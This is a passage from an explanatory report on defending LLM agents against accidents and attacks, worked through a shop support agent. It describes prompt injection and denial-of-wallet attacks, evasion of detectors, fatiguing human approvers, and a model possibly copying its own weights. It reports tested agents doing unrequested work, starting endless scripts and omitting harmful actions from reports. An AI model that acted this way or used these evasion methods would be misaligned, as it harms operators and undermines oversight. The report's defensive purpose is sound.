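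Smaller secrets can leave too quickly for a traffic cap to protect them. Some companies adapt a publicly available model to their work with a private add-on, which may take up only 10 to 200 MB. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that an attacker could copy such an add-on in 20 minutes to 8 hours under a cap that fits the ordinary traffic of a team of about 20 people.

Anthropic already uses limits of this kind on data leaving its systems. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes them as "preliminary" and more experimental than the company's other new security measures. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until it would be very difficult for an attacker to copy the model weights before someone noticed. As a side benefit, setting the limits had already forced its engineers to work out what data was leaving and why.

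Anthropic does not treat the limits as sufficient on their own. In February 2026, it considered whether Claude Opus 4.6 might copy its own weights to an outside server. The company rated its security measures for weights as a "weak mitigating factor" and relied more on monitoring and the model's apparent lack of inclination to try.

The security blog ai.rud.is summarizes the company's next risk report in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The summary lists outbound limits among ten measures that protect the weights, along with a requirement that a second person approve any access to them. The measures are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or states with previously unknown attack methods, who might find a route that the limit doesn't count. Anthropic removed its caveats about six of the ten measures from the public version of the report and didn't say which six. Anthropic's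 2025 description of the limit gives no figure for it, so outsiders can't calculate how many days a theft would take.

### Running up the bill on purpose

Some attackers want to run up a ruinous bill for the operator rather than steal anything. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* calls this "denial of wallet." The attacker triggers a large number of operations in a service that charges per use.

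An attacker can deliberately send an agent into the kind of loop that otherwise starts by accident. In the threat model of Hou and colleagues, an outsider can't change the agent's code but can set off such a loop by sending the agent ordinary requests, documents or support tickets.

A hard spending cap bounds the loss no matter who started the loop. But once the agent reaches the cap, it stops working for everyone, so an attack that runs up the bill (denial of wallet) becomes a denial of service, which may be what the attacker wanted.

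Suppose the shop's agent may spend $20 a day on its model, and answering the usual 80 emails costs $8. An attacker finds a message that sends the agent into a loop, which a step limit stops after $1 of spending. If the attacker sends 20 of these messages just after midnight, the shop loses $20 and none of its customers get an answer that day. If each unanswered email costs the shop $5 in sales, it loses another $400. Raising the cap to $200 would force the attacker to send 200 messages to use it up, but it would also let them waste ten times as much money.

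An adversary can also use a limit to block other people. If an agent can issue 50 refunds a day, a customer who talks it into 50 refunds of $1 gains only $50 but prevents anyone else from getting a refund that day. Similarly, someone who knows a username may be able to lock its owner out by repeatedly entering wrong passwords.

Shapira and colleagues tried to start loops in their two-week test of agents. The idea came from a false alarm, in which an owner saw two agents replying to each other, panicked and shut one down, although a person had been prompting them every few messages. A researcher who didn't own the agents then made four attempts to create a real loop. In the one that lasted, the researcher told two agents, Ash and Flux, to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The two kept replying for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens.

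The loop failed as a denial-of-wallet attack. At $15 per million tokens, 60,000 tokens cost 90 cents, although the owner may have paid for more tokens than those counted here. The loop used fewer than 7,000 tokens a day, so an ordinary daily cap would never have stopped it, but a limit on the number of replies in one conversation would have. The agents also did work that nobody had requested. They designed a protocol for coordinating with each other, and Flux scheduled a job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash.

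In one of the shorter attempts, Ash was asked to keep updating a file and checking it for changes. It started two background scripts with no stopping condition and announced that the setup was complete. Such scripts use the owner's computer but don't call a model, so they would not count toward a token cap.

The same researchers did more damage with far fewer actions when they targeted storage. One of them sent an agent about ten emails, each with a 10 MB attachment, and the owner's email server stopped working. The agent had not warned its owner that the messages were piling up. A daily limit on attachments from each sender would have kept space free for other people's mail.

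OWASP's 2025 entry recommends per-user quotas, timeouts and limits on queued actions. It also recommends "graceful degradation", which means keeping part of a service running under heavy load instead of letting it all fail. For example, when money runs low, the shop's agent could stop answering open-ended questions but still tell customers where their parcels are.

Unbounded consumption has since risen from tenth place on OWASP's list to sixth in the 2026 edition, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. ReversingLabs, a software security company, explains that practitioners' votes made up three quarters of each score and records of real incidents only one quarter, so the ranking doesn't measure how often such attacks happen.

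In the same article, Eilon Cohen of the security company Pillar Security says that limiting the rate of chat requests is no longer enough, because one request can set off hundreds of operations. Cohen recommends separate budgets for each user and session, along with limits on steps, tool calls and the number of tasks running at once.

With a budget of 50 cents per customer, an attacker would need 40 accounts to use up the shop's $20. That is little protection if anyone can open an account with just an email address. The shop could instead reserve $8 of the $20 for customers who have bought something before, so strangers could never use up more than $12.

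## Defense in depth against both faults and adversaries

Reserving part of a budget for known customers stops strangers from using it up, but it doesn't stop a single email from leaking the customer records. To prevent that, the shop needs safeguards besides its limits. Defense in depth means using several safeguards so that harm requires all of them to fail. Against random faults, a few mediocre safeguards can together work as well as a very good one. They give much less protection against an attacker, who can keep trying until all of them fail at once.

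### The same three layers against faults and attacks

Suppose the shop has three layers of protection that each miss 10% of harmful actions, and that their failures are independent. The chance that a harmful action gets past all three is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

If the agent makes two serious mistakes a month, one will get through about every 42 years.

An attacker doesn't have to wait that long. If each try independently has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of *n* tries succeeds is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which reaches 63% after 1,000 tries. A rate limit reduces *n*. If the shop allows ten tries a day and a weekly review finds and stops the attacker, the attacker gets at most 70 tries, and the chance falls to about 7%.

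An attacker who can tell which layer blocked a try, and can reuse whatever got past the earlier layers, can beat the layers one at a time. Each layer then takes ten tries on average, so beating all three takes about 30 tries instead of 1,000.

| Situation | Tries | Chance that something gets through |
|---|---:|---:|
| One random fault | 1 | 0.1% |
| Attacker who repeats independent tries, with the rate limit | 70 | 7% |
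| Attacker who repeats independent tries, without it | 1,000 | 63% |
| Attacker who beats one layer at a time, with the rate limit | 70 | 98% |

The 7% figure also holds only if the shop can count tries. A quota on outgoing emails doesn't count them, because a failed attack may not produce an outgoing email. The shop would have to count incoming messages, but one message can contain several planted instructions. If each sender has a separate allowance, 15 accounts provide 1,050 tries a week. An attacker can also practice on a similar agent at home, where no limit applies, and send the shop only the version that worked. Finally, the review has to catch the attack. If it misses the attack for 14 weeks, the chance of success exceeds 60%.

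The 0.1% for random faults is optimistic too if the layers share a weakness. Suppose 1% of faults get past all three layers for the same reason, perhaps because all three rely on the same language model. Even if each layer still misses only 10% overall, about 1.1% of faults get through, 11 times the original estimate.

### Measured success over repeated tries

Companies that sell AI models now publish some figures on repeated attacks. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from tests by the security firm Gray Swan. VentureBeat gives figures for an agent that operates a graphical interface, taken from Anthropic's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6.

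Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, tested a more capable attacker. Sixteen agents worked in eight teams, shared notes and could look up one another's best attempts. Each agent could try up to 20 texts per scenario, for a total of up to 320. The agents had to make a model take an action unrelated to the user's request, such as recording a blood pressure reading when asked to book a tutor. In the strongest pairing, Google's Gemini 4 Argon was both attacker and target, without the extra defenses Google normally puts around it.

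The last column of the table shows what the success rate would have been if every try had the same independent chance as the earlier ones.

| Target | Success after fewer tries | Success after more tries | Expected from independent tries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% after 1 | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% after 1 | 78.6% after 200 | nearly 100% |
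| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% after 150 | 34% after 320 | 26% |

Both Claude models resisted attack better than the simple formula predicts, probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others and repeated attempts don't help with the harder ones. Argon did worse than predicted. Differences between scenarios would have had the opposite effect, so the attacking agents most likely learned as they went.

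A limit on tries therefore helps, but how much depends on where it is set. Cutting an attacker from 320 tries to 150 reduced the success rate against Argon from 34% to 13%. Against Opus 4.5, a limit of ten tries instead of 100 would have roughly halved the success rate but still left it at 33.6%. The agent's environment can matter more than the limit. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 failed even without added safeguards.

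Newer models resist attacks better. The Decoder reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios, and that attackers given 15 attempts in a broader Gray Swan test succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Operators should take such results seriously but not assume they will last. Attacks from a Gray Swan competition also succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models, but Kurakin and colleagues wrote their paper to show that a stronger attacker could still succeed. Argon resisted every attack from the three weaker Gemini models within 150 tries, but an attacker as capable as Argon succeeded in 13% of scenarios. Kurakin and colleagues recommend defense in depth instead of relying on the model alone.

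### Detectors that share a weakness

Adding more detectors is the easiest way to add layers, but it may add very little protection. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defenses, most of which had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. They adapted their attacks to each defense, without restricting computing power, and beat most of the defenses more than 90% of the time.

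Four of the 12 were detectors, which scan text for signs of an attack. The attacks got past three of them in over 90% of cases and past PIGuard, the most resistant, in 71%. One successful text looked like an office policy requiring staff to log every calendar change by deleting a tracking file, whose number it gave. A detector that flagged such sentences would also flag a lot of real office mail. Combining several detectors did not solve the problem, because one harmless-looking text can get past all of them. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

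Their attackers could see each detector's confidence score, which few outsiders could. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacker who learned only whether each attack worked and had six rounds to revise it. On an agent running GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard had blocked every attack in a fixed set, but 28% of the revised attacks succeeded. That is far below 71%, although the studies used different models. Hiding the reason for a refusal probably slows an attacker down, but it doesn't make the detector as effective as it appeared in the fixed test.

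Layers can also weaken each other. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, compared a model with a version trained to resist injected instructions. They asked both to summarize emails and flag anything suspicious. Neither obeyed the planted instructions, but the original model flagged 90% of them and the trained version only 55%. For an operator who relies on those warnings, the training would make attackers harder to find.

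A check in ordinary code fails consistently rather than at random. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets from nine defense setups. Every setup that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked. The only one that held used a program to check each response before the user received it, and it had no leaks in 15,000 attacks. If such a program blocks a text once, it will block it every time, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating it and has to find a gap in the rule, which will then work every time.

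### Permissions and checks on arguments

Permissions restrict which tools and data an agent can use, and argument checks restrict the details of each call. Both lower *h*ₘₐₓ, the most harm that one action can do. For the shop, a program could let the agent open only the records of the customer who wrote in. Before a refund, it could check that the order belongs to that customer, that the amount is at most $40 and that the order has not already been refunded. The last check also prevents a looping agent from refunding the same order repeatedly, without needing a count.

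Hong and colleagues tested such rules on agents for airlines, cars and medical records. When no program enforced the rules, between 20% and 78% of runs broke at least one enforceable rule, even though the agent's instructions contained all of them. The 78% came from medical tasks in which a simulated user tried to talk the agent into a violation. With the program in place, the rate was zero by design, because the program rejects any call that breaks a rule. That rate does not measure harms that no rule covers.

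The results on usefulness are more informative, because blocking actions could easily have made the agents worse. With GPT-5, the share of completed tasks rose from 68% to 70% for the airline agent, from 59% to 72% for the car assistant and from 59% to 67% for the medical agent. The airline gain is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign of a loss. When the program blocked a call, it returned the rule the call had broken, and the agent could often find an acceptable way to finish.

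Some rules are too vague for a program to check. One airline rule forbids the agent from offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks. Hong and colleagues suggest a cruder version that blocks compensation until the customer writes the exact word "compensation". That would prevent an overgenerous agent from offering money by mistake, but a fraudster who knows the rule can get past it by typing the word.

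### Separating untrusted data from instructions

Prompt injection works because an agent can't always treat an outsider's text as information rather than an order. Databases once had a similar problem, in which attackers typed commands into form fields. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that programmers fixed it by settling the structure of a command before inserting the user's text, not by improving detection. Ordinary language has no such structure, so a model can't reliably separate orders from information, and a program outside the model has to control what the outsider's text can influence.

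CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, labels each piece of data with its origin and permitted recipients, and a program checks these labels before each tool call. ROPE, a similar system, accepts a sensitive detail such as a payee only if it traces back to the user. Progent checks each call against a list of what the agent may do for the current task. All three limit what planted text can make an agent do, even when the model follows it.

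These systems have done better than detectors against attackers who adapt. Narisetty and colleagues found that Progent cut the success rate of attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and that an attack written specifically against it succeeded only 2.6% of the time. They used one small model and one handwritten attack, so this alone is weak evidence. Ma and colleagues got a similar result with a stronger attacker and other models. On GPT-4o-mini, their attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time without a defense and 7.7% with Progent. In both tests, Progent cut successful attacks by a factor of about six or seven, but a patient attacker could still succeed.

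Separation works best when the user's request is precise. Ma and colleagues compared requests that spell out every detail with requests that leave the action to outside content, such as doing everything on an online to-do list. With PIGuard, attacks succeeded in 17% of the precise cases and 54% of the open ones. With Progent and ROPE, attacks succeeded in at most 11% of cases for any type of request. Progent often limits the agent to reading when the request is that open, and ROPE rarely lets an attacker's payee through because it doesn't trace back to the user.

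If the shop forbade outsiders' emails to influence what its agent does, the agent would have nothing to do, because those emails are the requests it handles. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that this problem is general. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and says that the department head has approved it. A rule that accepts such claims will let liars through, but ignoring them means rejecting true ones as well. They conclude, in an argument they call informal, that no fixed rule can stop every attack of this type without also blocking legitimate requests.

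The argument holds only if the agent can't check the claim. If the company records approvals in its accounting system, a program can look for the department head's approval there and ignore the email. Similarly, the shop can look up whether a customer bought the item. The dilemma remains for claims that can't be checked against a record, such as a customer's claim that a parcel arrived broken. For those, the shop can set a small refund limit and accept that some people will lie.

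### Human approval

A person can judge things that neither a count nor a simple rule covers, such as whether an unusual refund makes sense. Human approval therefore suits rare actions with serious consequences. It limits harm only if the person sees exactly what the program will do and the program then does exactly that.

People also get tired, and McKerchar warns in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, a guide from the security company Sophos, that "humans rubber-stamp when asked too often". The guide cites no data, but the workload alone makes this plausible. If the shop's staff had to approve all 80 daily emails and spent 30 seconds on each, approvals would take 40 minutes a day, nearly all of it on harmless messages.

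Suppose the approver is one of the three layers above and misses half of the harmful actions instead of 10% because of fatigue. The chance that an action gets past all three layers rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, and the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 70 tries rises from 7% to 30%. An attacker could cause this fatigue by sending dozens of harmless requests before the harmful one. A limit on how many approval requests one sender can trigger would make that harder.

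McKerchar recommends approving safe, frequent actions automatically and asking a person only about rare and irreversible ones. The A-VIP defense for shopping agents similarly asks only about products that cost more than the cheapest suitable one. The shop might require approval only when an email has an attachment or goes to an address that isn't on the order. If four emails a day needed approval, staff could spend five minutes on each, for a total of only 20 minutes.

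A manipulated or misaligned agent may also describe an action misleadingly, so the approval screen should take its details from the tool call itself. McKerchar suggests tying each approval to a specific request with a passkey or a fingerprint, so that the agent can't fake an approval or reuse an old one.

### Reversible actions and monitoring

Being able to undo actions reduces lasting harm, even when nobody can predict which actions will be harmful. Railway now gives customers 48 hours to reverse a deletion, which protects them equally against a confused agent and a hijacked one. Emails are harder to undo, but the shop could hold each one for half an hour before sending it. That would give it time to stop a leak, but answers would be slower.

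The delay protects only if someone notices the problem in time. A random fault may happen at any hour, but an attacker who knows about the delay will act when people are least likely to be watching, such as at three in the morning. An attacker will also prefer irreversible actions, whereas an accident is irreversible only by chance.

Monitoring helps people notice problems sooner. McKerchar recommends scanning outgoing traffic for passwords and unusually large uploads, which many companies can do with equipment they already own. Tools that monitor a computer for malicious programs are less useful against accidents. They record what ran but not what the user wanted, so if an agent deletes the wrong folder, the command looks normal.

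The monitoring also has to be independent of the agent, because agents often leave harmful actions out of their reports, as the experiments on ordinary errors showed. Blocking the sender may not end an attack, since any text planted in the agent's stored memory loads again in every later session. A weekly review therefore has to clean the memory as well.

### Combining the layers for the support agent

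The earlier bound on a day's harm, *Q* × *h*ₘₐₓ, shows how these layers combine without depending on detection rates. The quota sets *Q*, permissions lower *h*ₘₐₓ, and if somebody notices and stops the agent within *T* days, then:

total harm ≤ *Q* × *h*ₘₐₓ × *T*

With 200 emails a day and a weekly review, the shop's bound is $700 million if any email can leak all the customer records. Restricting the email tool so that the worst email costs $500 reduces the bound to $700,000. Reviewing daily instead of weekly then reduces it to $100,000, and a quota of 100 emails a day reduces it to $50,000. Halving the cost of the worst email, the time between reviews or the number of emails a day halves the bound, whether a loop or an attacker causes the loss.

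An attacker who adapts can raise a detector's miss rate from 10% to 100%, but can't turn a $500 action into a $500,000 one if the permissions hold. Limits on the size of an action therefore still protect against an adaptive attacker, provided the operator has the right numbers and the limits meet the conditions for robustness, such as counting every route to the harm.

The table shows what each layer does for the support agent.

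| | Quantity limits | Permissions and argument checks | Separating data from instructions | Human approval | Reversible actions | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Loop** | Stop it at the limit | Stop repeated refunds of one order, but not repeated emails | No effect | Stops it if the repeated action needs approval | Allow staff to cancel the excess refunds | Shortens it |
| **Single-action accident** | Little effect | Prevent it if a rule covers the action | Little effect | Prevents it if the approver spots the mistake | Repair a deletion, but not an email already sent | Finds it afterwards |
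| **Manipulation** | Cap refunds and, if the shop counts them, tries | Limit which records and refunds the attacker can reach | Blocks many planted instructions | Helps unless the attacker tires or deceives the approver | Help until the attacker chooses something irreversible | Can reveal repeated tries |
| **Misalignment** | Cap the total if every route counts | Limit what the agent can reach | Little effect, because the goal is the agent's own | Helps if the screen shows the real action | Help until the agent chooses something irreversible | Works only if the agent can't alter the records |

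Quantity limits are the main protection in the first row but offer almost none in the second. Only permissions and argument checks protect substantially in every row, and even they can't prevent all loops. Many of the entries for manipulation and misalignment depend on a condition, and an attacker will look for one that the shop has failed to meet.

### Lost usefulness and false assurance

Some layers that protect an agent also make it worse at its job. In tests by Ma and colleagues, agents completed a quarter to a half fewer ordinary tasks when protected by PIGuard or another detector, because the detectors removed harmless text along with the attacks. DRIFT, which restricts an agent to a plan based on the user's request, reduced task completion with Claude Haiku 4.5 from 70% to 46%. Progent and ROPE reduced task completion by at most seven percentage points.

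CaMeL was the most effective defense overall, and it reduced task completion the most on four of the five models. Its developers had reported a smaller drop, from 84% of tasks completed without it to 77% with it, but they used a more capable model. This drop may explain why, according to McKerchar, none of the mainstream agent programs has adopted CaMeL or a similar design.

That seems to conflict with Hong and colleagues' finding that rules involve no trade-off. The results probably differ because they wrote their rules by hand for agents with narrow jobs, whereas the other systems have to work out what to allow for each new request. A company whose agent does whatever employees ask will therefore face a larger trade-off than a company with a single support agent.

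A cap may also make people careless about the other layers. An operator who sees the limit stop several loops may conclude that the agent is safe and give it access to more data. In the shop, giving the agent the full customer records would raise the most that one email could cost from $500 to $500,000, while the quota stayed at 200 and the dashboard looked the same. Nobody seems to have measured how often operators do this, so the effect is plausible but not established.

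Published safety tests do little to correct that impression. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 sets of tests for agent safety and security and found that 61% state no rules for how the agent should behave. Another 24% give only general goals, such as refusing requests that are "unsafe", without defining the word. An operator can easily tell whether an agent stayed under 200 emails, but with tests like these it is much harder to tell whether those emails were acceptable.

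### Research on faults and research on attacks

Few researchers study faults and attacks together. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 262 papers on testing agents and similar systems. Of the 61 mainly about safety in a broad sense, 23 covered only accidents and malfunctions, 29 covered only attacks, and nine (15%) covered both.

The methods also differ. Three of the papers on accidents used an assurance case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough, and five tested systems together with a physical process. None of the papers that dealt only with attacks did either. Mirto and colleagues warn that covering one problem does not cover the other, and that nobody should assume a defense against prompt injection will work together with a safe shutdown procedure.

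The survey counts papers without judging their quality, and a single reviewer chose which to include. A paper on attacks may also describe a safeguard, such as a permission check, that would stop accidents too, even if the paper doesn't mention them. The count is therefore better evidence that researchers work separately than that their safeguards don't overlap.

### Accidents and attacks in nuclear regulation

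Analyzing accidents and attacks separately can be reasonable, and nuclear regulators do it deliberately. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses probabilities to analyze accidents. If a pump and its backup each fail once in 100 uses, both fail together once in 10,000, provided their failures are independent. Analysts then look for causes that could disable both. At Fukushima in 2011, one tsunami flooded nearly all the plant's emergency generators, so having many of them helped very little.

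That method doesn't work well for sabotage, because nobody can calculate how often attackers will choose a particular plant, and they would deliberately target the pumps that matter. The NRC instead assumes that an attack happens. It requires the plant to be able to defeat a "design basis threat", which specifies the attackers' weapons, skills and possible help from an insider. A 2005 law requires exercises with mock attackers at least once every three years.

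The shop could do the same on a small scale. It can use its own records to estimate how often faults occur, and look for causes that would defeat several layers at once. For attacks, it can assume an attacker who controls the text of incoming emails, knows every limit and has practiced on a copy of the agent, then calculate the most the attacker could take before the next review. A misaligned agent, which already has access to the tools, corresponds to the insider in the nuclear rules.

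The comparison is limited because attacks on nuclear plants are rare and expensive, while anyone can send a malicious email to thousands of agents. Operators of agents can therefore observe real attempts. McKerchar cites a Google study of public web pages that found 32% more malicious injection attempts in February 2026 than in November 2025. Such counts can show that attacks are becoming more common, but not how likely the next attacker is to find a gap.

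The NRC also requires plants to check whether a change made for safety weakens security, or the reverse. A locked door slows down an intruder, but also an operator running to a fire. Similar conflicts arise with agents. Automatic retries get an agent past a brief network fault, but also give an attacker extra tries. In tests by Hong and colleagues, clear error messages helped agents correct their mistakes. But if the shop's agent repeats such a message in its reply, the attacker learns which layer blocked the attempt. In the earlier example, that information cut the number of tries needed from about 1,000 to 30. The shop can still help its agent correct mistakes by giving it the full explanation and having a program send the customer a fixed refusal.
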